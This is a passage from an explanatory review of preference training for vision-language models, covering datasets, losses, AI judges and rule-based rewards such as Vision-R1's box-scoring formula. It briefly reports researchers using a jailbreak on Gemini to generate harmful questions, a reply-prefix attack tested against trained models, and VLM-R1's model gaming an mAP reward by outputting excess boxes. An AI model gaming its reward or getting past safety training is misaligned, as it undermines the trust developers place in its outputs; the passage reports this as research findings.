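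Zhang and colleagues also tried setting $\beta$ from DPO's implicit reward, as earlier work on text had done, which would have avoided a separate reward model. This didn't work, and they suggest that either the implicit reward is too unreliable for images or carefully ranked human data has too little noise for the method to correct.

### Results of training on MM-RLHF

With MM-DPO and the full dataset, LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved on most of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used:

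| Test of LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour, average of six tests (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| WildVision, comparisons won | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' 96 questions, average rating | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| The same questions, answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
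| MME-RealWorld, high-resolution images | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| RealWorldQA, everyday scenes | 66.4% | 65.8% |

The fall in unsafe behaviour is partly due to some tests resembling the training data. The two largest improvements were on tests from VLGuard, a safety dataset that also supplied many of the training questions. Without those two tests, the average still fell by about half, from 25.2 to 12.1 percent. But the model became slightly more likely to describe content that an attacker had hidden in an image (40 percent of cases, up from 37), and its score for identifying risky objects fell from 82 to 76 percent. The safety tests also don't count refusals of harmless questions, although the better conversation scores make it unlikely that these became common.

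GPT-4o judged the WildVision comparisons and had also written some of the answers in the training data. A policy that learned to write more like GPT-4o could win more often for that reason alone. The results on the 96 questions also call for caution, because the average rating rose by 0.86 points but the number of answers containing a hallucination did not change. The same thing happened with LLaVA-RLHF.

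Scores fell slightly on all three tests that use high-resolution images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset, which has few very large images because they selected images for variety, not resolution. They also froze the image encoder during training, so it couldn't learn to pick up finer detail from the preference data.

Smaller models gained much less. For the 0.5-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, WildVision wins rose only from 12.6 to 14.6 percent and unsafe behaviour fell from 65.4 to 47.1 percent. It isn't clear how much the weighting contributed to these results. Zhang and colleagues show its advantage over ordinary DPO only in a chart based on a fifth of the data, so most of the improvement could come from the human labels.

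### Mixed preference optimisation

The methods so far aim mainly to reduce hallucinations and improve conversation. Reasoning is difficult for a different reason: the answers are long, and each step depends on the model's earlier ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 percent on MathVista when it answered directly, but 56.8 percent when it reasoned step by step. They attribute the lower score to the gap between training and use, which harms long answers more.

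DPO alone didn't solve the problem. After training on a large number of pairs, models sometimes repeated themselves or failed to give sensible reasons. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore combined three losses in what they call mixed preference optimisation (MPO):

$$\mathcal{L}=0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}$$

- **The preference loss** is the DPO loss, which teaches the policy which of two answers is better.
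- **The quality loss** judges each answer separately. It pushes the implicit reward of a chosen answer above a threshold and that of a rejected answer below it. The threshold is a running average of recent implicit rewards.
- **The generation loss** is the fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, divided by the answer's length. It rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely.

The quality loss resembles the anchor in mDPO, but its threshold moves. If the implicit rewards of all answers fall, the threshold falls too, so preventing a general decline depends mainly on the generation loss.

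To compare the losses, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on pairs built from M3CoT, a set of multiple-choice questions that need several steps of reasoning:

| Training of InternVL2-8B | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| Preference loss only (DPO) | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| Quality loss only | 78.1% | 78.4% |
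| Preference and generation losses | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7% | 79.1% |

DPO made direct answers much better, but the model still scored lower when it reasoned step by step. Adding the generation loss raised step-by-step accuracy by 6.2 points, and adding the third loss raised it by only another 0.2. Training on something besides the margin therefore seems to matter more than the exact mixture of losses. The reference model also has to stay fixed. A version of DPO that updated it every few steps reached only 66.8 percent step-by-step accuracy.

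### How MPO builds its pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues built about 3 million preference pairs without paying anyone to compare answers. They used two methods, depending on whether a question had a known answer.

For each question with a known answer, the model wrote up to 32 solutions. Those that reached the right result could serve as chosen answers, and the others, including any without a clear final answer, as rejected ones. Each question yielded at most 15 pairs, for a total of about 2.5 million. This method still depends on people, because the correct answers mostly come from existing datasets. It also checks only the result, so a solution that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning would count as a chosen answer. The experts who worked on Multimodal RewardBench found many such solutions.

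The known answer also has to be easy for a program to match. Wang, Chen and colleagues left out general questions about photographs because the known answer is often a single word, and a program would mark a synonym or a full sentence as wrong.

For these and other open-ended questions, they used the model's own answer as the chosen one. They then cut that answer in half, had the model complete the first half without seeing the image, and used the completed text as the rejected answer. If the first half describes a motorcycle at the side of a road, for example, the model might add a rider, because descriptions of motorcycles often mention one. This method produced another 750,000 pairs.

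The chosen answer may contain hallucinations too, but on average it should have fewer. When Wang, Chen and colleagues used such pairs to train InternVL2-8B, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 18.4 to 7.6 percent. A more elaborate method, RLAIF-V, reached 7.3 percent but used about 74 percent more tokens per pair. It also mattered where Wang, Chen and colleagues cut the answer, because removing only the last quarter left the two answers too similar, while removing three quarters made the rejected answer too obviously bad.

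### The effect on reasoning

On the full dataset, MPO raised InternVL2-8B's step-by-step score on MathVista from 56.8 to 67.0 percent, close to the 67.5 percent of a model in the same family with nearly ten times as many parameters. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached 64.2 percent, so the rejected answers and the additional losses account for about 3 of the 10 points. On M3CoT, the score rose from 57.0 percent to 67.8 after fine-tuning and 79.2 after MPO, so they account for about half of the gain. The training data included questions from M3CoT's own training set, so the gain would probably be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

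*InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied MPO to seven models, using about 300,000 preference pairs. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The last column shows whether the model itself wrote some of the answers in the pairs.

| InternVL3 model | Before MPO | After MPO | Gain | Wrote some of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 24.6 | 25.1 | 0.5 | No |
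| 2 billion | 30.7 | 32.4 | 1.7 | No |
| 8 billion | 41.4 | 44.3 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 9 billion | 41.6 | 43.1 | 1.5 | No |
| 14 billion | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 | No |
| 38 billion | 48.3 | 52.8 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 78 billion | 50.5 | 54.6 | 4.1 | Yes |

Every model improved, and larger ones generally improved more, but the gains were uneven across benchmarks. The 78-billion-parameter model gained 7.9 points on MathVision, a set of competition problems, but none on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge. For the 38-billion-parameter model, the DynaMath benchmark alone accounted for more than two fifths of the total gain.

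The table also suggests that preference pairs work best on the model that generated them. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models had nearly the same score before MPO, but the one that had generated some of the answers gained almost twice as much. This is weak evidence, because the two models have different language models and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.7 points from answers that other models generated.

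Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains from MPO mainly to the training method because, they say, its data was a subset of the fine-tuning data. The questions may have been a subset, but the fine-tuned models generated new answers for the preference pairs. A fair test would fine-tune the same models on only the new chosen answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues did this with InternVL2-8B, and the fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain on MathVista.

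## Replacing human labels with model feedback and constructed pairs

The 3 million pairs for mixed preference optimisation were built without human comparisons. Other teams have also built preference data without annotators, including for open-ended questions that have no reference answer. Some use a stronger model as the judge, some deliberately generate a worse answer, and others have a model judge its own answers. These methods cost far less than human labelling. The main risk is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the same error can appear in thousands of pairs.

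### Asking a stronger model to judge

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, used GPT-4V instead of human annotators. They collected 82,400 questions about 67,000 images and had at least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answer each question. GPT-4V then used the image to rate each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and gave a reason for each rating. The researchers paired answers to the same question, marked the one with the higher average rating as the chosen answer and dropped ties, which left 399,400 pairs, nearly five per question.

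Each rating cost about $0.0003, so the twelve ratings per question cost roughly $0.004 and labels for the whole dataset about $330. The exact saving over human labelling is uncertain. *VLFeedback* gives a factor of 45 in its text, but its table implies 125, and the 30 cents that Sun and colleagues paid per comparison implies 75. None of these figures includes the cost of generating the answers.

To check the labels, volunteers judged 200 of the pairs. GPT-4V's labels matched their judgements 76 percent of the time, the same rate at which the volunteers agreed with one another. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about 6 points. Equal agreement also doesn't make the labels equally useful, because when several annotators misjudge different pairs, their mistakes partly cancel out in training, whereas GPT-4V has the same biases on every pair. Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that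 it may favour long but inaccurate answers.

GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models that wrote answers. It rated its own answers 4.70 out of 5 on average, and those of the next-best model 3.95. GPT-4V was probably the strongest of the 12, so we would expect it to lead, but we can't tell from these ratings how much of its lead is a preference for its own writing.

Li, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. Its score on MM-Vet rose from 45.7 to 49.9, and its average rating on Sun and colleagues' 96 questions rose from 2.89 to 3.02. The method needed a lot of data, since training on a fifth of the pairs, about 80,000, gave an MM-Vet score of 45.1, no better than before training.

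They also tested whether GPT-4V's judgements were necessary, using MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1,439 for perception and Silkie scored 1,540. When they ignored the ratings and always chose the longest answer, the score fell to 1,334. When they always chose GPT-4V's answer, it fell to 1,210, because the model began to write detailed replies to questions that required short ones. Silkie therefore learned more from the ratings than how to imitate GPT-4V. However, plain fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers did slightly better than Silkie on MME perception (1,583) and MM-Vet (50.7), though it made the model worse at mathematics and college-level questions.

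### Model labels for safety

Training on all of VLFeedback hardly changed Silkie's safety, because few of the questions were about harmful requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, built a dataset of 100,788 pairs to improve safety. They listed 53 kinds of harm and searched a public image collection for pictures of each. Google's Gemini wrote a question for every picture and then two harder versions. Getting it to write the harder versions took a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Twelve models supplied the answers, and a safety classifier called MD-Judge sorted them. GPT-4V compared two answers to each question, in both orders, and picked the one that was more harmless and helpful.

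LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 percent of the 265 test questions before DPO on these pairs and to none afterwards. This test is favourable because the questions cover the same 53 categories as the training data and MD-Judge scored the answers. But the rate of successful attacks on a separate public benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, also fell, from 20.5 to 0.6 percent. Far fewer pairs would have achieved most of the improvement on the 265 questions, where the unsafe rate was 26 percent with 1,000 pairs and 2 percent with 5,000.

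The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions rose from 51 with 100 pairs to 70 with 90,000, so it doesn't seem to have become safe just by refusing everything. The contrast between answers mattered more than the safety of the models that wrote them. In experiments with about 10,000 pairs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a text attack that tells the model how to begin its reply. The attack worked 65 percent of the time when the answers in the pairs came from only the three safest models, 61 percent when they came from the five least safe, and 7 percent when they came from all 12.

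People agreed with GPT-4V on 94 to 98 percent of the sampled pairs, a much higher rate than for VLFeedback. The comparisons were easier because the two answers came from models with different safety ratings. MD-Judge still classed 12 percent of the chosen answers as unsafe, and the chosen answers were about a fifth longer than the rejected ones.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

GPT-4V is a commercial model, and weaker open models are poor at rating whole answers. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the task easier for them. A language model splits each answer into factual claims and turns each into a yes/no question. A vision-language model then uses the image to assign probabilities to "yes" and "no" for each question. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely.

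Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a clock at 11:20 and an empty wooden table. Answer A is "The clock reads around 11:20, and there is a bowl on the wooden table." Answer B is the same but gives the time as 9:40. The judge might produce these probabilities:

| Question | Yes | No | Appears in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clock read around 11:20? | 0.80 | 0.15 | A | Accepted |
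| Does the clock read around 9:40? | 0.25 | 0.70 | B | Rejected |
| Is the table wooden? | 0.95 | 0.03 | A and B | Accepted |
| Is there a bowl on the table? | 0.30 | 0.65 | A and B | Rejected |

A scores −1 and B scores −2, so A becomes the chosen answer even though it invents a bowl. The pair can still teach the model to read the clock, but not to avoid inventing the bowl. The score also does not penalise omissions, so "There is a table" would score 0 and beat both answers. For this reason, Yu, Zhang and colleagues drop pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word.

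Both answers in a pair are sampled from the model in training with the same settings, so they share a style and any mistakes are the model's own. Yu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the process four times, each time with 4,000 questions and new answers from the latest version of the model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took 48 hours of data collection and 6 hours of training on eight A100 processors. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the data cost about $770 for at most 32,000 pairs, or at least 2.4 cents per pair. That is more than GPT-4V's ratings cost, but it includes generating the answers. The method also allows new labels in every round, which Sun and colleagues had considered too expensive with human labellers.

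The judge was LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 34 billion parameters. After training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 54.5 to 10.5 percent. People also checked answers to the 146 questions used to test RLHF-V for hallucinations of every kind, and the share containing one fell from 67.1 to 44.5 percent. LLaVA-NeXT scored 53.4 percent on the same questions, so the trained model hallucinated less often than its judge. This is possible because checking a single claim is easier than writing a whole answer without mistakes.

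Most of the improvement came from splitting the answers into separate claims. In a smaller experiment, the same kind of judge gave each answer one overall score. People agreed with only 67 percent of the resulting pairs, and the trained model mentioned absent objects in 53.1 percent of its descriptions, almost as often as before training. When the judge scored each claim separately, people agreed with 97 percent of the pairs, and the trained model mentioned absent objects in 20.6 percent of its descriptions.

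### Making the worse answer on purpose

A developer who already knows which answer is worse doesn't need a judge. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SeVa. A model answers each question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy. The first answer is treated as chosen and the second as rejected. About half of 16,000 questions produced identical answers and were discarded, leaving roughly 8,000 pairs. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on them took 0.7 hours on eight processors.

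Moderate noise raised the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 37.2, but heavy noise raised it only to 34.6, probably because the answers became too obviously wrong. Fine-tuning on 132,000 additional ordinary examples reached 33.9.

SeVa doesn't check that the chosen answer is right. If the model describes a nonexistent rider on a parked motorcycle in the clear image but not in the noisy one, training favours the false answer. SeVa raised scores on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, by 7 to 9 points, but POPE rose only from 85.9 to 86.7, and accuracy on GQA, an older set of visual questions, fell from 62.0 to 60.7. The trained models wrote longer answers, which may have raised their GPT-4 scores.

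An example from Zhu, Zhao and colleagues shows how this can happen. Asked about a film still, LLaVA-1.5-13B vaguely described two men in suits. After training, it identified the film as *Casablanca* and said that Sydney Greenstreet played Victor Laszlo. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues present the new answer as improved knowledge, but Paul Henreid played Laszlo.

POVID pairs a good reference answer with two rejected ones. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how GPT-4V creates the first rejected answer by inserting false statements into the reference answer. The model being trained produces the second by responding to a noisy copy of the image. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that adding the noisy images improved results on every benchmark.

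The dataset has about 17,000 examples and seems to have little effect on hallucinations. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested the released model, 48.1 percent of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 54.5 percent for the original LLaVA-1.5. On the 146 questions that people checked, the rate was essentially unchanged at 67.8 percent.

### How a model learns the style of the mistakes

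A model asked to add a false statement to an answer often makes other changes too. It may make the answer longer or more elaborate, which gives DPO another way to lower its loss without using the image.

An example from *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) shows how the wording of a rejected answer affects what the model learns. Asked how many planes are in a picture, the chosen answer is "There are four planes visible in the image." Suppose the rejected answer is "Five planes can be seen in the image." The model can learn to prefer "There are" to "can be seen" without counting. If that preference alone produces a margin of 3 between the implicit rewards, the pair's weight in training falls from 0.50 to about 0.05, so the pair does little more to teach the model to count. Now suppose the rejected answer is "There are six planes visible in the image." The opening words are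 the same in both answers, so their contributions to the margin cancel. The margin then depends mostly on whether the model finds "four" more likely than "six", and the model needs the picture to tell which is correct.

Wadhawan and colleagues built a dataset of 30,000 pairs of this second kind, called VaPR. They took answers from LLaVA's fine-tuning data and had GPT-4o change only the words relevant to the task, such as a number, colour or position. GPT-4o didn't need the image, because it only had to make a given answer wrong. To keep it from repeating the same substitutions, they gave it a list of values it had already used. People checked 500 pairs and found that 97 percent met the criteria.

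They then compared VaPR with other datasets. The second column below gives the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Word changes between the two answers | Average difference in length (tokens) | Pairs in which the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55% |
| Calibrated self-rewarding | 97 | 27 | 62% |

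On the datasets with larger differences, DPO soon learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones and then stopped improving. Wadhawan and colleagues take this as a sign that it had found a shortcut.

But the number of changed words isn't a good measure of that risk. The answers in RLAIF-V differ by twice as many words as those in POVID, yet RLAIF-V reduced hallucinations far more. Two samples from the same model can share few words without either having a recognisable style, and random differences mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. The model can exploit a difference only if it runs in the same direction in most pairs. VaPR still has one such difference, since its rejected answers are longer in 79 percent of pairs, though usually by only about one token.

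Across ten benchmarks, training on VaPR improved LLaVA-1.5 by an average of 6.5 percent, Qwen2-VL by 4.0 percent and Qwen2.5-VL by 1.5 percent, so the newer models gained less. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-32B gave 99 percent of the performance, but for Qwen2.5-VL a loss of 1 percent would remove most of the gain.

The method also relies on the original answers being right, so some chosen answers probably contain hallucinations carried over from LLaVA's fine-tuning data.

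### Models that judge their own answers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues also tried RLAIF-V without a stronger judge, having OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, check the claims in its own answers. On the 146 questions, the share of its answers containing a hallucination fell from 52.7 to 35.6 percent, below GPT-4V's 45.9 percent. A model can therefore correct some of its own mistakes, at least when it is better at answering short yes/no questions than at writing descriptions.

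A model that judges its own answers can't correct a mistake that it also makes as a judge. Suppose the model wrongly identifies a woman as riding a parked motorcycle. When asked to check each claim with a yes or no, it accepts that a woman is riding the motorcycle and marks the claim that nobody is riding it as an error. The false answer becomes the chosen one, and DPO makes it more likely. In the next round, fewer of the sampled answers are right, and eventually there may be no right answers left to learn from.

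Self-judging methods therefore need a signal from outside the model. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) describes one such method, which builds answers sentence by sentence. It scores each candidate sentence with the model's language decoder, then corrects that score with a second one for how relevant the sentence is to the image. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair. The model is trained on these pairs, and the process repeats.

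The relevance score has to be accurate and have enough weight to change the ranking. Suppose the model's own score is 0.8 for the false sentence about the woman and 0.3 for the sentence that nobody is riding, and the relevance scores are 0.4 and 0.7. Simple averaging would give 0.60 and 0.50, so the false sentence would still rank higher.

Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Human Data*, go further and start from images alone. The model writes a question about an image, checks that the question is relevant and answerable, and tries again if it isn't. It then writes a caption and uses the caption to improve its answer, which becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer comes from a corrupted copy of the image. An additional loss makes the caption more likely, to keep the model's attention on the image's content. They report results competitive with methods that use outside information.

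The only outside signals here are the image and the assumption that corrupting it makes answers worse. Everything else comes from the model, so one misperception can affect several steps. If the model wrongly detects a rider, it may generate a question about the rider, classify the question as answerable, mention the rider in the caption and use the caption in an attempt to improve the answer. The additional loss then makes that caption more likely too.

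Wadhawan and colleagues tested the released versions of several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. CV-Bench covers counting and spatial relations.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | CV-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 30.9 | 62.1 | 85.9 |
| POVID | 70.1 | 31.8 | 62.3 | 86.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 73.1 | 29.3 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| Calibrated self-rewarding | 69.5 | 30.6 | 61.1 | 86.2 |

All three methods raised the score for open-ended conversation by about 5 to 8 points, but did little for the other skills. RLAIF-V, which was very effective against hallucinations in descriptions, lost 7 points on POPE's yes/no questions about objects. A developer who measured only hallucinations in descriptions would have missed this drop. The model may have become too reluctant to say that an object is present when it is, but we can't tell from overall accuracy alone.

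### Whether model labels can match human ones

Zhang and colleagues, who collected the MM-RLHF dataset, argue that models miss subtle differences and so can't yet replace careful annotators. In one example from their data, a geometry problem asks for a side length but doesn't give enough information to find it. Qwen2-VL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted it anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked Qwen2-VL's wrong answer first. The human annotator noticed that the problem had no solution. In another example, the question asks about a detail that isn't in the picture, and GPT-4o favoured the answer closest to its own guess.

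These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Zhang and colleagues also cite GPT-4o's score of 74 percent on their own test pairs, but people would score 100 percent because their rankings are the correct answers. They single out long, detailed answers as especially hard for models to judge, yet GPT-4o got 95 percent of those pairs right and only 56 percent of the pairs with short answers. However, each category has only about ten questions, and GPT-4o scored much lower overall when another team repeated the test.

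Others have found model labels to be as good as human ones or better. Li, Xie and colleagues trained one model on the 1,400 human corrections in RLHF-V and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled. The GPT-4V labels improved perception and MM-Vet scores more, while the human corrections reduced hallucinations more but lowered the MM-Vet score. This is mostly because the RLHF-V annotators corrected only hallucinations, while VLFeedback includes questions about documents, medical images and many other subjects.

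Yu, Zhang and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the same images and questions for both kinds of data. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned absent objects in 28.5 percent of its descriptions after training on the human corrections, and in 10.1 percent after training on pairs labelled by LLaVA-NeXT. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because LLaVA-1.5-7B had generated all the answers in the model-labelled pairs but none of the answers that people corrected.

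In a third version of the experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept the rejected answers from the model-labelled pairs but replaced the chosen ones with the human-corrected text. The rate rose to 25.7 percent, most of the way back to 28.5. The human text was more accurate, so the rate probably rose because the text differed in style from LLaVA's own writing and gave DPO a shortcut. The experiment is good evidence for training on a model's own answers, but much weaker evidence on whether a person or a model should label them, because nobody labelled those same answers by hand.

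The results from MM-RLHF that favour human labels have the opposite problem, because much stronger models wrote the answers that humans labelled. A fair test would give the same answers to annotators and to a model judge, train one policy on each set of labels, and compare the two policies.

The agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because each team measures something different. Li, Xie and colleagues report 76 percent agreement with people for VLFeedback, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues report 92.3 percent for the same dataset. The higher figure counts a label as correct if people think the chosen answer is at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count as agreement.

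Judges have also improved since most of these experiments. Gemini 3 Pro does much better than GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench, which weakens any argument based on GPT-4o's failures. But GPT-5.2 still did poorly on MM-RLHF's test pairs, and a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy.

### The human work that remains

These methods remove the step in which someone compares two answers, but people still do much of the remaining work, or did it earlier for another purpose.

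Some of that human work went into training the models that act as judges. In *Synth-Align*, Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024) used models to generate both the images and the answers, and kept about 9,000 preference pairs. ImageReward, an image-scoring model, picked the best of four generated pictures for each description, and a reward model based on Llama 3 then picked the best and worst answers. No annotator took part, but ImageReward had been trained on human ratings of pictures. Someone else had already collected those ratings, so Wijaya and colleagues paid nothing for them.

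Their formula for scoring answers includes only the text, so the second judge apparently wasn't given the images. Even so, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers containing a hallucination fell from 51 to 25 percent on Sun and colleagues' 96 questions. Wijaya and colleagues note that the rejected answers tended to be speculative and repetitive. A model can learn from text alone to avoid speculation, which helps with some hallucinations but doesn't teach it visual skills such as reading a clock.

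Constructed pairs depend on earlier human work through the data they start from. VaPR and POVID build pairs by adding errors to good answers from existing datasets. SeVa needs no answers, but it takes its images and questions from two human-compiled collections. The method by Tan and colleagues relies least on human work, since it needs only unlabelled images.

People also decide what counts as a better answer. Li, Xie and colleagues wrote the definitions that GPT-4V used for its ratings, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues based their 53 kinds of harm on AI companies' policies and earlier research. Such criteria can be applied to any number of pairs, and a mistake in them can affect just as many, so people need to check samples of the results. These checks are small. For VLFeedback, volunteers judged 400 comparisons, about one for every thousand pairs in the dataset.

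Evaluation can take more effort. To test RLAIF-V, Yu, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 360 questions about 120 images. GPT-4V often got the presence and number of objects wrong, so they didn't trust it to judge answers from the images. They paid annotators about $10 an hour to correct and extend a detailed description of each image, and GPT-4 checked the answers against these descriptions. The descriptions averaged 706 words and went through at least three rounds of revision. People agreed with 96 of 100 of GPT-4's verdicts.

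Zhang and colleagues also suggest using their reward model alongside annotators to reduce the cost of labelling training data. A model could label the easy pairs and pass those with close scores to annotators. That would save most of the annotators' time, but it wouldn't catch the judge's error on the geometry problem with no solution, where it gave a plausible reason for the wrong choice.

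## Replacing the reward model with rules that check the answer

If a dataset records that nobody is riding the motorcycle in an image, a program can check a model's answer to "How many people are riding the motorcycle?" without a human or a judge model. Developers call this a rule-based or verifiable reward. It takes almost no compute, and the same answer always gets the same score. But the program can only reward answers it can identify as correct, and someone has to supply the correct answers.

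### What a program can score

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to check, since the program only has to compare letters. Counts, species names and values read off a chart can be checked in much the same way, perhaps with some tolerance for numbers. The program has to find the answer in the model's output before checking it, so most methods also reward the right format, such as putting the answer between two fixed tags.

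Locations need a measure of closeness, because a predicted box almost never matches the stored one to the pixel. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of }A\cap B}{\text{area of }A\cup B}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A box around the whole photograph scores 0.2 if the motorcycle's box fills a fifth of it.

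When there is one object to find, the IoU can be the reward. With several objects, the program has to match boxes to objects and handle missing and surplus boxes. *VideoSeg-R1* (2025), a method for locating objects in video, adds $1/\max(N,K)$ to the reward for every matched box with an IoU above 0.5, where $N$ is the number of real objects and $K$ the number of predicted boxes. Dividing by the larger number lowers the reward for missed objects and for surplus boxes.

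A less carefully designed formula can lead to reward hacking. *VLM-R1* (2025) first rewarded its model with mean average precision (mAP), the standard benchmark score for detecting objects. The model learned to output far too many boxes, and its benchmark results got worse. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the remedy, a factor that reduces the reward for redundant boxes.

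### How Vision-R1 scores a list of boxes

Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, built a reward from three parts and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 49,000 examples. The program first pairs the predicted boxes with the real objects. Suppose there are $N$ objects and $M$ predicted boxes, and box $i$ has an IoU of $u_i$ with its object. A box counts as valid if its IoU is at least 0.5. The reward is then

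$$R=\underbrace{1}_{\text{format}}+\underbrace{\frac{\text{number of valid boxes}}{N}}_{\text{recall}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{valid }i}u_i}_{\text{precision}}$$

with 0 instead of 1 for the format if the answer does not follow the template. Recall measures how many of the objects the model found, and precision measures how well its boxes fit.

For example, a model might draw four boxes on a photograph with five objects, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Three boxes are valid, so recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4, or 0.575. The plain reward is 1 + 0.6 + 0.575 = 2.175.

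Zhan and colleagues sharpen this reward with two more thresholds. Recall and each box's IoU count as 0 if they fall below the lower threshold and as 1 if they reach the upper one. In the early stage of training, the lower threshold is 0.5 and the upper one 0.75. In the late stage they are 0.75 and 0.9, and a box needs an IoU of 0.75 to be valid. The same four boxes then score as follows:

| Version of the reward | Format | Recall | Precision | Total |
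|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.575 | 2.175 |
| Early thresholds | 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65 | 2.25 |
| Late thresholds | 1 | 2/5, which counts as 0 | (1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45 | 1.45 |

Early training favours finding more objects, while late training favours drawing tighter boxes. Suppose the model adds a rough box around the fifth object, with an IoU of 0.55. Under the early thresholds, recall rises to 4/5, which counts as 1, and the total reward rises from 2.25 to 2.63. Under the late thresholds, the new box isn't valid and only lowers the precision, so the total falls from 1.45 to 1.36. Adding many boxes that match nothing lowers the reward in both stages. Ten of them would reduce the early reward from 2.25 to 1.79.

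### What the training achieved

Zhan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs with boxes around 80 kinds of object, and ODINW-13 combines 13 smaller datasets on subjects from aerial pictures to potholes. The columns for these two give mAP, which rises when a model finds more objects or draws tighter boxes. The last three columns give scores on tests of general visual questions, charts and broad image understanding.

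| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO | ODINW-13 | GQA | ChartQA | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 37.0 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 76.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | 23.6 | 35.0 | 53.5 | 83.4 | 76.2 |
| Vision-R1 | 26.6 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 75.5 |

The method's headline gain of 50 percent is the relative improvement on COCO, from 17.7 to 26.6. Fine-tuning achieved about two thirds of that gain, so the reward accounts for about 3 of the 9 points.

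On ODINW-13, the reward raised the average by about 9 points, while fine-tuning lowered it. Just over half of that gain came from a single dataset of mushroom photographs, where mAP rose from 7.0 to 67.7, according to the supplement to *Vision-R1*. On the other 12 datasets, the reward raised the average from 39.5 to 44.3 and fine-tuning lowered it to 37.3. The reward still beats fine-tuning by a clear margin, but its typical gain is about 5 points. For Griffon-G, the other model, the average over all 13 datasets rose from 43.8 to 46.3, only one point more than with fine-tuning. The training data included examples from COCO and ODINW-13, so neither test shows how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of picture.

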